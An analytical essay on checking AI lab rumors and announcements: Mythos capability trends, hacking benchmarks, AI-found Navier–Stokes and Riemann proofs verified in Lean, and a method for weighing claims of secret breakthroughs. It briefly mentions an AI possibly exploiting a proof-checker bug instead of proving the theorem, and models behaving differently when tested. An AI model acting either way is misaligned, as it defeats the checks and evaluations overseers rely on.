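The April system card for Mythos Preview reported an upward bend in Anthropic's capability trend, with a wide range for how sharp it was. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, gave a simpler comparison. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the scores of eight earlier models, ending with Opus 4.6, on its version of Epoch AI's index. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. At that rate, 5.8 points is 0.43 years of progress, which put the model about five months ahead of the trend.

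The five-month figure doesn't show that "twice as good" was false, because the index can't measure whether one model is twice as good as another. It estimates a model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, and a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the two. If Anthropic added 100 points to every model and every benchmark, the index's predictions would stay the same. Opus 4.6 is near 153 on Anthropic's chart and Mythos Preview near 161, but that doesn't make Mythos Preview 5% better, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

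Differences between scores are meaningful, so the rumor can be restated as a claim about gains. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6, and the old trend would have added about 2.3 points in that time. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, Mythos Preview gained 2.3 points plus the extra 5.8, for a total of 8.1. That is about three and a half times the expected gain, so on this reading the rumor understated the gain.

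Task length, which had been doubling roughly every four months, is another measure. If it keeps moving together with the index, a model five months ahead should handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the trend predicted for that date. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the trend predicts about 17 hours after two months, so a model five months ahead should reach about 41. METR's tests could establish only that Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours, which is consistent with a model on trend and with one that handles tasks more than twice as long as expected.

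On individual tests, how well the description fits can depend on whether one counts successes or failures. Anthropic reported that the success rate on CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws in real software, rose from 67% to 83%. That is an increase of about a quarter, while the failure rate fell by about half. In another test, an outside partner gave models an unpublished machine learning problem with five key insights to rediscover. Opus 4.6 found two and Mythos Preview found four. That is twice as many, but five insights are far too few for a general conclusion, and the partner was comparing the model with its predecessor, not with a prediction.

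The rumor was presumably about how Mythos compared with Anthropic's own expectations, which none of these calculations use. When a lab plans a large run, its staff usually try smaller ones first and extrapolate. Anthropic's staff knew how big Mythos was going to be, so they may have expected it to beat a trend fitted to smaller models. If so, Mythos Preview could have been five months ahead of the public line and still have performed exactly as they predicted. It could also have beaten their prediction by a lot. Anthropic would have to publish its forecast from before the run to settle the matter.

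The 5.8-point figure is also uncertain. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable set could have given the model's strengths more or less weight. The newest model on a chart can also look like a break from the trend simply because there are no later models to compare it with. To test for this, Anthropic repeated the analysis for each earlier release date, using only the data available at the time. It still judged Mythos Preview to be above the trend, with "quite large" error bars.

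Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above the old trend line, which is within the margin of error. The April result therefore gave little support to anyone who had taken the March rumor to mean that all of Anthropic's models were now improving faster. That reading looked more plausible by autumn, when METR found that Anthropic's scores had been rising nearly twice as fast since late 2025.

### Explanations for the jump

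Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to "specific human research advances", which it kept secret. This slightly supports Curran, because it is evidence that Mythos was more than a larger version of earlier models. Anyone who guessed in March that Anthropic had discovered something was probably right.

But a research advance could also be a better way of choosing training data, a more efficient training method, or a new way to grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Curran's inference didn't account for these possibilities, and a surprising result is about as good evidence for each of them as it is for a new architecture.

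Size probably contributed to Mythos's gains, since Anthropic's draft described the new tier as larger than Opus. Latent Space passed on a rumor that Mythos was the largest successful training run ever and guessed, with a question mark, that it had more than 10 trillion parameters. If size accounts for much of the gains, Mythos is evidence against the strong version of the scaling-wall claim, which holds that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing better models. Outsiders can't say how strong that evidence is because they can't separate the effect of size from that of the secret research.

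Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, doubted that a research breakthrough or larger pretraining was the main cause of the model's skill at hacking. Beren suspected that Anthropic had, for the first time, seriously trained a model on cyberattacks with reinforcement learning. This is plausible because a computer can automatically check whether an attack worked. In February, OpenAI had described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it had directly trained to find software flaws.

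Beren's explanation fits hacking better than other skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend on cybersecurity benchmarks, compared with five months on Anthropic's general index. Special training could account for some of the difference, but it would not obviously improve academic reasoning, where Anthropic's draft also reported much higher scores. Several causes may well have contributed, and Anthropic's interviews with its own researchers are the only direct evidence about any of them.

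Later releases haven't resolved the question of architecture. Anthropic didn't disclose the architecture, size, data or training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 when it launched them, according to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. Neither Curran's breakthrough nor the claim that there wasn't one has therefore been confirmed.

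### Curran's claim in June

In June 2026 Curran made a more concrete claim, that Anthropic had finished training a stronger Mythos-class model. TheWinCentral, a technology site, described the source as an update dated June 22 on an internal Anthropic portal and said Curran attributed it to Anthropic's "Model Intelligence Team". The site also suggested that the model might be called Mythos 5.1 or Mythos 6, and noted that Anthropic had confirmed none of this.

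The site relied on screenshots and summaries circulating online. Its story is more convincing because it includes a portal, a date and a department, which sound like things somebody has seen. The article reports that the model had completed training, but its list of the update's contents mentions the completion of pretraining, not of training as a whole. Those are different events, possibly months apart.

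TheWinCentral also speculated that government restrictions might speed labs up, because by its account the update came nine days after the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Even if every detail were right, the timing couldn't support that idea, because a run that ended nine days after the order had almost certainly begun long before it.

Anthropic's August risk report covers the period up to July 15, and staff were already using Model 2 heavily by then. Anthropic had therefore probably finished a usable version by late June or soon after, which is good support for Curran's main point. However, Anthropic hasn't said when training ended or whether Model 2 is the model Curran had heard about.

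Curran deserves some credit for being right, but not much, because the claim was safe. Anthropic routinely trains exploratory models, so a person with no sources could announce in any June, and probably in any other month, that the company had finished training something stronger than its best product, and would often be right. Saying how much stronger would have been riskier. Model 2's lead of about 1.5 points on the general index was small, and people who heard "stronger Mythos-class model" in June may well have expected another jump like April's.

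### Patel's theory in August

Around August 17, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis suggested that Anthropic had already trained Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. Axios paraphrased the idea, writing that Patel had "theorized" it. One commenter soon predicted a release before the end of the year, and accounts that post with siren emojis spread the rumor further.

Anthropic had published its risk report on August 14, the Friday before. Anybody who read it, or the coverage in Axios, knew about Model 2 and that staff used it to generate data. Someone could have reached Patel's theory without a leak by assuming that Model 2 was Mythos 2 and that the data was for the next model.

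Patel may have had an inside source. SemiAnalysis has many contacts in the industry, and someone with a source might also wait for a public document before speaking. A leak would be easier to believe if the theory had included a detail that wasn't public on August 17 and that Anthropic later confirmed, but the version in Axios has no such detail. The name also fits badly, since Anthropic was already selling a Mythos 5, although Patel may only have meant a second generation. He could have offered the theory just as easily without a source, so it is almost no evidence that he had one and is most fairly described as inference.

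Patel's firm had made a similar claim before. In December 2024 SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus, withheld it, and used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The following month Dario Amodei wrote that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in training Sonnet, "contrary to some rumors". Amodei had an interest in how people saw the company's costs, but his denial was specific, and lying would have been foolish when so many employees could contradict him. Outsiders can easily guess that a lab uses a large secret model to train its next one, because doing so is sensible, but in this case the guess seems to have been wrong.

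By 2026 the claim was more likely to be true. The part about Mythos 2 was true in substance and already public. Whether the part about Mythos 3 was true depends on what "train" means. If it means that Model 2 wrote some of the data or code that went into a later model, the claim is likely true, though Anthropic hasn't said which models the data was for. If it means that Model 2 was running the development of its successor, METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence against it. Followers who believe the singularity has begun will assume the stronger meaning, which the wording allows.

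### The rumors people remember

These cases can't show how often lab rumors are true, since the way a rumor turned out affects whether people still discuss it. Q* is famous partly because o1 followed it. If OpenAI's reasoning research had failed, only a few specialists would remember the name.

Suppose that 200 rumors about labs appear in a year and 40 of them are true. People remember half of the true ones, because the event reminds them, and one in twenty of the false ones. They then remember 20 true rumors and 8 false ones, so it seems to them that 71% of rumors come true, when only 20% do. These numbers are invented, but people will overestimate how often rumors come true whenever they remember true ones much more often than false ones. Skeptics can make the opposite mistake if they collect embarrassing failures like the strawberry teaser and forget that the reports about Orion were right.

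Later documents can also confirm a true rumor more easily than they can refute a false one. A lab that has a secret model may eventually release it or mention it in a risk report, but if the model never existed, the lab will probably publish nothing, and believers can say for years that it is still hidden. False rumors therefore tend to stay "unresolved", which makes them look more credible than they should. Researchers could test rumors more fairly by saving every post by a chosen set of accounts over a fixed period, deciding in advance what would count as a hit, and reporting the unresolved claims beside the others.

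The verdicts in the table apply to these claims only.

| Rumor | Part of the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Q*, November 2023 | A new method was improving AI's mathematics | Largely confirmed |
| | It was close to AGI or a threat to humanity | Unsupported |
| | It caused Altman's firing | Contradicted by OpenAI's summary |
| Strawberry teaser, August 2024 | New architecture on August 13, then the singularity | False |
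| Scaling wall, November 2024 | Orion was a disappointing improvement | Largely confirmed |
| | AI progress had hit a wall | False |
| Mythos, March 2026 | Anthropic had trained an unusually strong model | Confirmed |
| | It was twice as good as expected | Above trend, but too vague to score |
| | The cause was an architectural breakthrough | Unresolved |
| Curran, June 2026 | A stronger model had finished training | Probably true, but a safe guess |
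| Patel, August 2026 | Anthropic had trained a successor to Mythos | True in substance, but already public |
| | The successor was training Mythos 3 | Plausible if it means supplying data, otherwise unsupported |

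## Lab announcements checked by outsiders

An announcement is easier to test than a rumor because it is a specific claim made by a named company on a known date. But many readers judge announcements mainly by who makes them. Some believe a lab because it has access to the model and they don't. Others assume that whatever a company says about its own product is marketing. Both habits have misled readers in cases that outsiders could check.

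### The case for suspicion

Labs have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic raised $81 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation when it went public on November 19, 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). At that valuation, news that lifts the share price by 1% is worth $15 billion to shareholders.

Labs also choose which results to publish. If two rival labs have equally good models and luck decides the winner on each of 20 benchmarks, each lab can expect to win about ten. If each publishes only its wins, both can truthfully print a table in which their own model always comes first.

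Scoring rules can mislead readers too. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks for its study of Mythos Preview and found that their rules varied a lot. Many scores count a single attempt at each task, but OpenAI counts a success on its own simulated networks if the model gets through at least once in 16 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 20% of the time would pass by that rule about 97% of the time. OpenAI's rule is sensible for judging danger, since real attackers can also keep trying. But someone who compared the 97% with a rival's single-attempt score would greatly overrate OpenAI's model relative to the rival.

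Some warnings also serve as advertisements. *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) applies this argument to the Hugging Face hack in July, quoting the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun on OpenAI's habits: "loudly proclaim how dangerous AI is, and investors will hear how powerful it is."

A lab with a truly dangerous model would have the same reason to talk about it, so a warning alone is weak evidence either way. In the Hugging Face case, readers also had evidence that didn't depend on OpenAI's motives, because the victim's chief executive seemed to back OpenAI's account while his company was still investigating.

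### GPT-2 in 2019

Thickstun traces the pattern to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI released a small version but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, saying it was worried about uses such as fake news, impersonation and spam. News outlets turned this into headlines about an AI "too dangerous to release", and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

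Wilkins adds that the warning fed the hype and that OpenAI later got $1 billion from Microsoft. Microsoft did invest that July, but the fact that the investment came after the warning doesn't show that the warning caused it. Microsoft presumably considered more than a press release before investing that much.

OpenAI had called the staged release an experiment, and the nine months gave outside researchers time to study how convincing the model's text was and how to detect it. But the delay could not have kept the model from determined people for long, since by August two computer scientists from Brown University had built and released their own version of the full model.

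GPT-2's ability was real but modest. The flood of machine-written text that OpenAI worried about came years later, from much better models. OpenAI was roughly right about the kind of harm, but wrong, or at least far too early, to expect it from GPT-2.

People now cite GPT-2 whenever a lab withholds a model. The comparison with Anthropic is fair to raise, because Dario Amodei and Jack Clark both worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2. Readers can learn something about how cautious the two are from a false alarm over one model, but almost nothing about what a different model can do seven years later.

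### Withholding Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, after the leak, but kept it off general sale because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave partner organizations access to the model and up to $100 million in credits to find and fix flaws in important software.

Skeptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed to match Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and had launched without leading to a catastrophe. AISLE, a security startup, reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The lead maintainer of curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, saw no evidence that Mythos found problems any better than earlier tools. Mythos had reported one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives in curl.

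In June, Epoch AI gathered the public evidence and separated two skills that both sides had often treated as one. The first is finding a flaw in software, and the second is exploiting a known flaw, which means working out how to use it to crash a program or take control of it.

The skeptics were mostly wrong about exploitation. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the models is uncertain, but their scores clearly differed on newer and harder tests.

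Epoch AI also explains why informed people had thought the two models were equal. Some early comparisons used an unfinished snapshot of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. People had read these results correctly, but the results couldn't show the difference between the finished Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used its own simulated networks to test the later version. Mythos Preview completed an attack on one of them, Cooling Tower, in 3 out of 10 attempts, and no other model had done so. Ten attempts is a small number, but Anthropic had no say in the choice of test.

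The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organizations. The count was 2.42 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.62 times in May.

That is weaker support for Anthropic than it looks, because spending on the search for flaws had also jumped. If a team spends $1 million to find 100 flaws with an old model and $4 million to find 362 with a new one, the count rises by 262%, but the cost per flaw also rises, from $10,000 to about $11,000. Epoch AI doesn't know what the organizations spent, so it can't say how many of these flaws an earlier model would have found on the same budget. A fair test would give both models the same code, money and time.

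AISLE's result supports the idea that earlier models were already good at this, but less than it first appears to. AISLE isolated the relevant code before showing it to the small models, and recognizing a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it in a million lines. AISLE also sells security software, so the marketing argument applies to it too.

The curl result is similarly limited, because several AI tools had reportedly scanned curl already and there may have been very little left to find. The result is evidence that the older tools were good, as Epoch AI concludes, but readers can learn little from it about how Mythos Preview would do on software that nobody had scanned.

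Anthropic's partners reported favorably on the model, with some qualifications. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model on par with elite security researchers but said the model had found no entirely new class of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models, including OpenAI's as well as Anthropic's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Partners with early access have some reason to be polite, so these qualifications are more informative than the compliments.

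Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, and that its advantage in finding them probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Many headlines claimed more than this, but the conclusion doesn't support dismissing the model as "just hype" either.

### Whether the predicted harm followed

None of this shows that releasing Mythos Preview would have caused a disaster. Epoch AI thinks that if such abilities were widely available, defenders would probably have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Anthropic gave the model only to defenders, so a spring without a surge in attacks could mean either that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger or that withholding the model had worked.

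GPT-5.5 is better evidence for the skeptics because customers could use it. Its launch suggests that a model somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview doesn't immediately cause chaos, at least with OpenAI's safeguards in place. We can't infer from it what Mythos Preview would have done without such safeguards.

The jump in recorded vulnerabilities doesn't measure harm either. Most were presumably flaws that defenders found and could fix, so the 262% might be good news. The public records could also help attackers by showing them where to look until everyone has installed the fixes.

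Mythos Preview's abilities and the harm it could cause should be judged separately. Outsiders had confirmed much of what Anthropic said about its abilities within about two months. Judging the harm depends partly on what would have happened if Anthropic had decided differently. Even a later rise in cyberattacks wouldn't by itself prove Anthropic right, because investigators would still have to show that the attackers used models at least this strong and couldn't have done the same with weaker ones.

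### The Erdős problems

The first famous mathematical announcement from this period was wrong, although such announcements look easier to check. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that records which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more.

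Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. On the website, "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that already contained solutions. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the results, conceded that the solutions came from the literature but pointed out how hard such papers are to find.

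Bubeck had a point, since GPT-5's help would be very welcome to a mathematician who might otherwise spend a year on a problem that somebody solved decades ago in different terminology. But OpenAI's staff announced a different ability from the one the model had shown, and an email to Bloom would have prevented the mistake.

The error was about who had found the proofs first, so checking whether they were correct would not have prevented it.

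### Navier–Stokes and the rumor behind it

People who remembered the Erdős episode had good reason to be wary on September 8, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, under the Navier–Stokes equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on it. When the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution, it included this version of the problem among those it would accept.

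On September 1, people at OpenAI heard a rumor that somebody had resolved two of the institute's Millennium Prize problems. It traced back to Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had actually solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The rumor prompted OpenAI to set an internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems, and on September 5, after 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 AI agents had a proof for Navier–Stokes. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

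The first reports were cautious about the result but took the computer check seriously. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* said the check gave mathematicians confidence, but added the caveat "if the result holds up to further scrutiny". Scientific American wrote that Lean all but guaranteed the proof's correctness. A month later, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) listed the result among formally proved theorems, alongside classics such as the four-color theorem.

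The computer check couldn't show who deserved the credit. Both teams built on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which stacks infinitely many well-behaved solutions to produce infinite speed. The pair's version needed a rough outside force, and the remaining step was to make that force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

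Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's products in their work, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from that work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it cannot rule this out. OpenAI also points out that its proof differs significantly from theirs. This is evidence against copying, but a hint about which approach works could help a model and leave little trace in the finished proof. Outsiders would need OpenAI's training records to investigate. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the dispute raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use labs' tools for unpublished discoveries.

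The human contribution is also easy to understate. The agents found the proof, but people directed the search. According to OpenAI's own account, staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When the agents solved a version of the Euler problem, staff moved others over to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. Live Science reported OpenAI's estimate that the search would have cost a customer $15 million, so few outsiders could have repeated it even with the same model.

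### What "checked in Lean" covers

Lean has a small core program, the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or what they hoped to gain.

People still have to confirm that the code states the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The post's short Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of that version, but a subtler mistake could produce a statement that is true, easy to prove and different from the one people care about.

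Xena found larger gaps in the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the results, 290 came with Lean code, but for about 38 of those the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so. Three other papers, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

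The kernel could also have a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner hadn't seen an AI try to do so unless asked. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a mistake. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof.

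### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. In August 2026 Anthropic published a related result by an unreleased version of Claude and said plainly that the model had not resolved the hypothesis. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. The article fairly corrected anyone who had misread the news, but readers could not use it to predict what would happen next.

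On November 20 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. There were several reasons to doubt the claim. He worked for Anthropic, which had gone public the day before. There was no paper, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, and he admitted that he hadn't mastered much of the mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that forecasters on Metaculus had expected a solution around 2035. Claude, when asked, had estimated a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window.

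Volunteers confirmed in about a day that the proof was correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes their checks. The theorem uses a definition of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several independent checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) notes that a few of the slowest runs hadn't finished by the morning of November 22, but no check had rejected anything.

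The low prior mattered little here because the checks were such strong evidence. With Claude's 0.05% as the prior, the odds start at about 1 to 2,000. If a false proof had only a one-in-a-million chance of passing all those checks, and a true one was sure to pass, Bayes' rule raises the odds to about 500 to 1 in favor. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, but a checker, unlike a press release, can provide a likelihood ratio of roughly that size.

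Public opinion changed more slowly. The Associated Press wrote that Alpöge "claims" to have solved the problem, which was reasonable on the first evening. Hours after the announcement, the Clay Institute's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved, and the institute's president said that assessing a solution takes time. But many people later spread a supposed debunking of the proof, as Singal (2026) describes in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*. After the checks, a serious debunking would have had to show that the theorem was misstated or that several independent checkers had all failed.

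Judging the proofs by motive would have misled people here. On the same day, Alessandro Maria Masullo of Stanford, who had no product to sell, put forward a separate proof of a more general hypothesis. He had developed the proof without AI. Yet IANS (2026) reported that mathematicians had raised problems with his draft while Alpöge's proof was passing its checks. Masullo himself said the 940-page manuscript was far from ready. Experts have to read such a manuscript line by line if it has no formal version.

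Alpöge's claim of a proof was true, but nobody had checked a minor detail in his note, which said that a version in ordinary language had run to more than 250,000 pages. News reports repeated the figure, and according to Maier, Thomas Bloom was more surprised by the length than by the claim of a proof. As Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge admitted three days after the announcement that the number was a joke and the real length was about 60,000 pages.

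The timing remains open to interpretation. Alpöge said he made the discovery late on the Sunday before the stock market debut, asked Amodei about announcing it, and published the day after the debut. Maier reports that he rejected the cynical explanation. An announcement meant to raise the price at which Anthropic sold its shares would have made more sense before the sale. Good news the day after could still please new shareholders, but that doesn't affect whether the proof is right.

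It is harder to establish how much of the proof was Claude's. In the note, Alpöge says he pointed the two of them toward combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with a key choice, the length of a chain of constructions that made an old method work for whole numbers. His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6, so a competitor also contributed. The account is detailed and generous, but Alpöge is an Anthropic employee describing the company's product. Giving the same model the problem without his hints would be a useful test, as long as it couldn't look up the answer.

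When Maier wrote, nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the whole proof. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that he expected the argument to satisfy him but would still have to work to understand it. Landymore describes mathematicians who doubt the value of proofs that people can't follow. Their complaint about the purpose of mathematics is serious, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

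### Claims that no checker can settle

Outsiders could settle the Riemann claim in days because all the evidence was in the files. They didn't need to have access to the model or trust Anthropic, but they did need powerful computers. When Anthropic asked the person who wrote the Xena post to look at its 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. But anyone with enough money can rent such a machine, and many people can repeat the check.

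Outsiders can check some claims about hacking quickly. For example, a defender can test in an afternoon whether an exploit works. Checking a claim that a model is much better than the last one takes longer, because testers have to agree on the tasks and the budget, and they need access to both models.

A claim that a model is safe covers situations nobody has tested, so no number of successful tests can prove that a model is perfectly safe, though one clear failure can show that it isn't. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. At a million uses a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way when it is being tested, and either assumption can be wrong.

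Claims about how much AI speeds up a lab's research depend on how fast the lab would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. Even after METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, a wide range of answers remained plausible. More staff and time would help, but they still wouldn't let anyone observe Anthropic working without AI over the same months.

Secrecy also makes outside checking more difficult. OpenAI could publish its Navier–Stokes proof without revealing how it had trained the model, but evidence about research speed is harder to separate from trade secrets, as the redactions in METR's assessment showed.

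## How to assess a claim of an unannounced breakthrough

Someone who hears that a lab has a secret breakthrough can't check it directly, as they could by compiling a proof or testing an exploit, but they can still work out how likely each part of the story is and what should change their mind. An invented post might read, "Lab X just finished its big run. Way better than expected, totally new method, and it's already improving itself." Most posts aren't worth all of the steps below, but one that could affect somebody's job, savings or vote might be.

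1. Write the claim so that it could prove false. "Way better than expected" could become "before July 2027, the lab or an outside tester will publish scores that put this model at least six months ahead of the lab's earlier trend".
2. Split the claim into parts that could be true or false separately.
3. Find the first source. Follow the links back to somebody who saw or heard something, and count only people with information of their own, since copies add no evidence.
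4. Ask how the source could know each part, and what they gain by telling it. An engineer at a chip supplier might know the size of a run but not the model's scores.
5. Compare similar past claims, and choose them before looking up how they turned out. In the famous rumors since 2023, the claim that a new model or method existed usually held up better than claims about what it meant.
6. Check that the claim is physically possible.
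7. Look for traces in documents and in what the lab does.
8. Give each part a probability, as a number with a date.
9. Write down what would change that number, and roughly by how much.

It's best to take the first two steps before reading other people's reactions, because a reader who starts with those may judge someone else's version of the claim.

"Better than expected" needs extra care in step 4 because it depends on a prediction that labs do make but outsiders haven't seen. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a raw model predicts text, can help forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. A researcher who has seen the forecast and the result can say that the model beat expectations, but a friend of that researcher may only know that people at the lab seemed excited.

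### Why each part needs its own probability

The invented post makes four claims. The probabilities below are also invented, and each one assumes that the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Probability if the earlier claims are true | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| The training run has finished | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The model is far above the trend | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| A new method is the reason | 0.3 | 0.072 |
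| Runaway self-improvement has started | 0.1 | 0.0072 |

The run has probably finished, but the probability that the whole story is true is only about 1 in 140. An enthusiast with good evidence that the run finished might treat it as proof of the rest and believe the whole post at 80%, which is more than a hundred times too high. A skeptic who finds runaway self-improvement absurd might also reject the claim that the run finished, and be wrong about the most likely part of the story.

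Confirming one part of the story also raises the probability of the whole story less than people tend to expect. If the lab confirms that the run has finished, that probability rises only from 0.0072 to 0.009. If outside tests then show that the model is far above the trend, the probability rises to 0.03.

This method can also mislead, because splitting a claim into enough parts can make it look hopeless. Ten parts at 0.7 each multiply to less than 0.03. The result is valid only if every part is necessary and each probability assumes the earlier parts are true. Evidence for one part often makes the next more likely, which people tend to forget when they estimate each probability separately.

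The probability of 0.0072 covers only this particular story. Runaway self-improvement could also have begun without a new method, for example because a much larger model was good enough at research. If that had a 2% chance in the cases where the model is far above the trend for some other reason, it would add 0.24 × 0.7 × 0.02, or about 0.003, bringing the total probability that runaway self-improvement has begun to roughly 0.011.

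### Checking the computation

Some rumors include enough detail for a reader to check whether the lab could have done what they describe. Suppose a rumor says a lab used 10²⁷ operations to train a model on 100,000 chips. Each chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, but chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, so assume the run averages 40% of that speed.

- Each chip does 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.
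- All 100,000 chips together do 10²⁰ a second.
- The run takes 10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

If the rumor also says that the run began six weeks ago and has finished, the lab would have needed about 276,000 such chips, so something in the rumor is wrong. A rumor that passes this check is possible, but many false rumors would pass it too.

Outsiders know some of these inputs much better than others. Manufacturers publish the top speed of their chips, though a chip may run about twice as fast with less precise numbers. Purchases, power contracts and satellite photographs give a rough idea of how many chips a lab has, but not how many it used for one run. Labs seldom publish their utilization. The total number of operations is usually the hardest to estimate. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text and by the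 number of pieces it trains on, but labs tend to keep both numbers secret.

The length of the run is proportional to the number of operations and inversely proportional to the chip count, speed and utilization. At 30% utilization the run takes 154 days, and at 50% it takes 93. If the estimates of chip count, speed and utilization could each be wrong by a factor of 1.2, and the errors are independent, the typical range is about 84 to 159 days. If all three estimates are too high by that factor, the run takes 200 days.

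An error in the number of operations can be far bigger. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures, Sam McCandlish said that people often overestimate how much computing power Anthropic uses to train its models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many took far fewer. On the 100,000 chips in the example, 10²⁶ operations take less than 12 days. A reader who assumed that every leading model needs 10²⁷ operations would have rejected a true rumor about a two-week run.

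### Traces in documents and conduct

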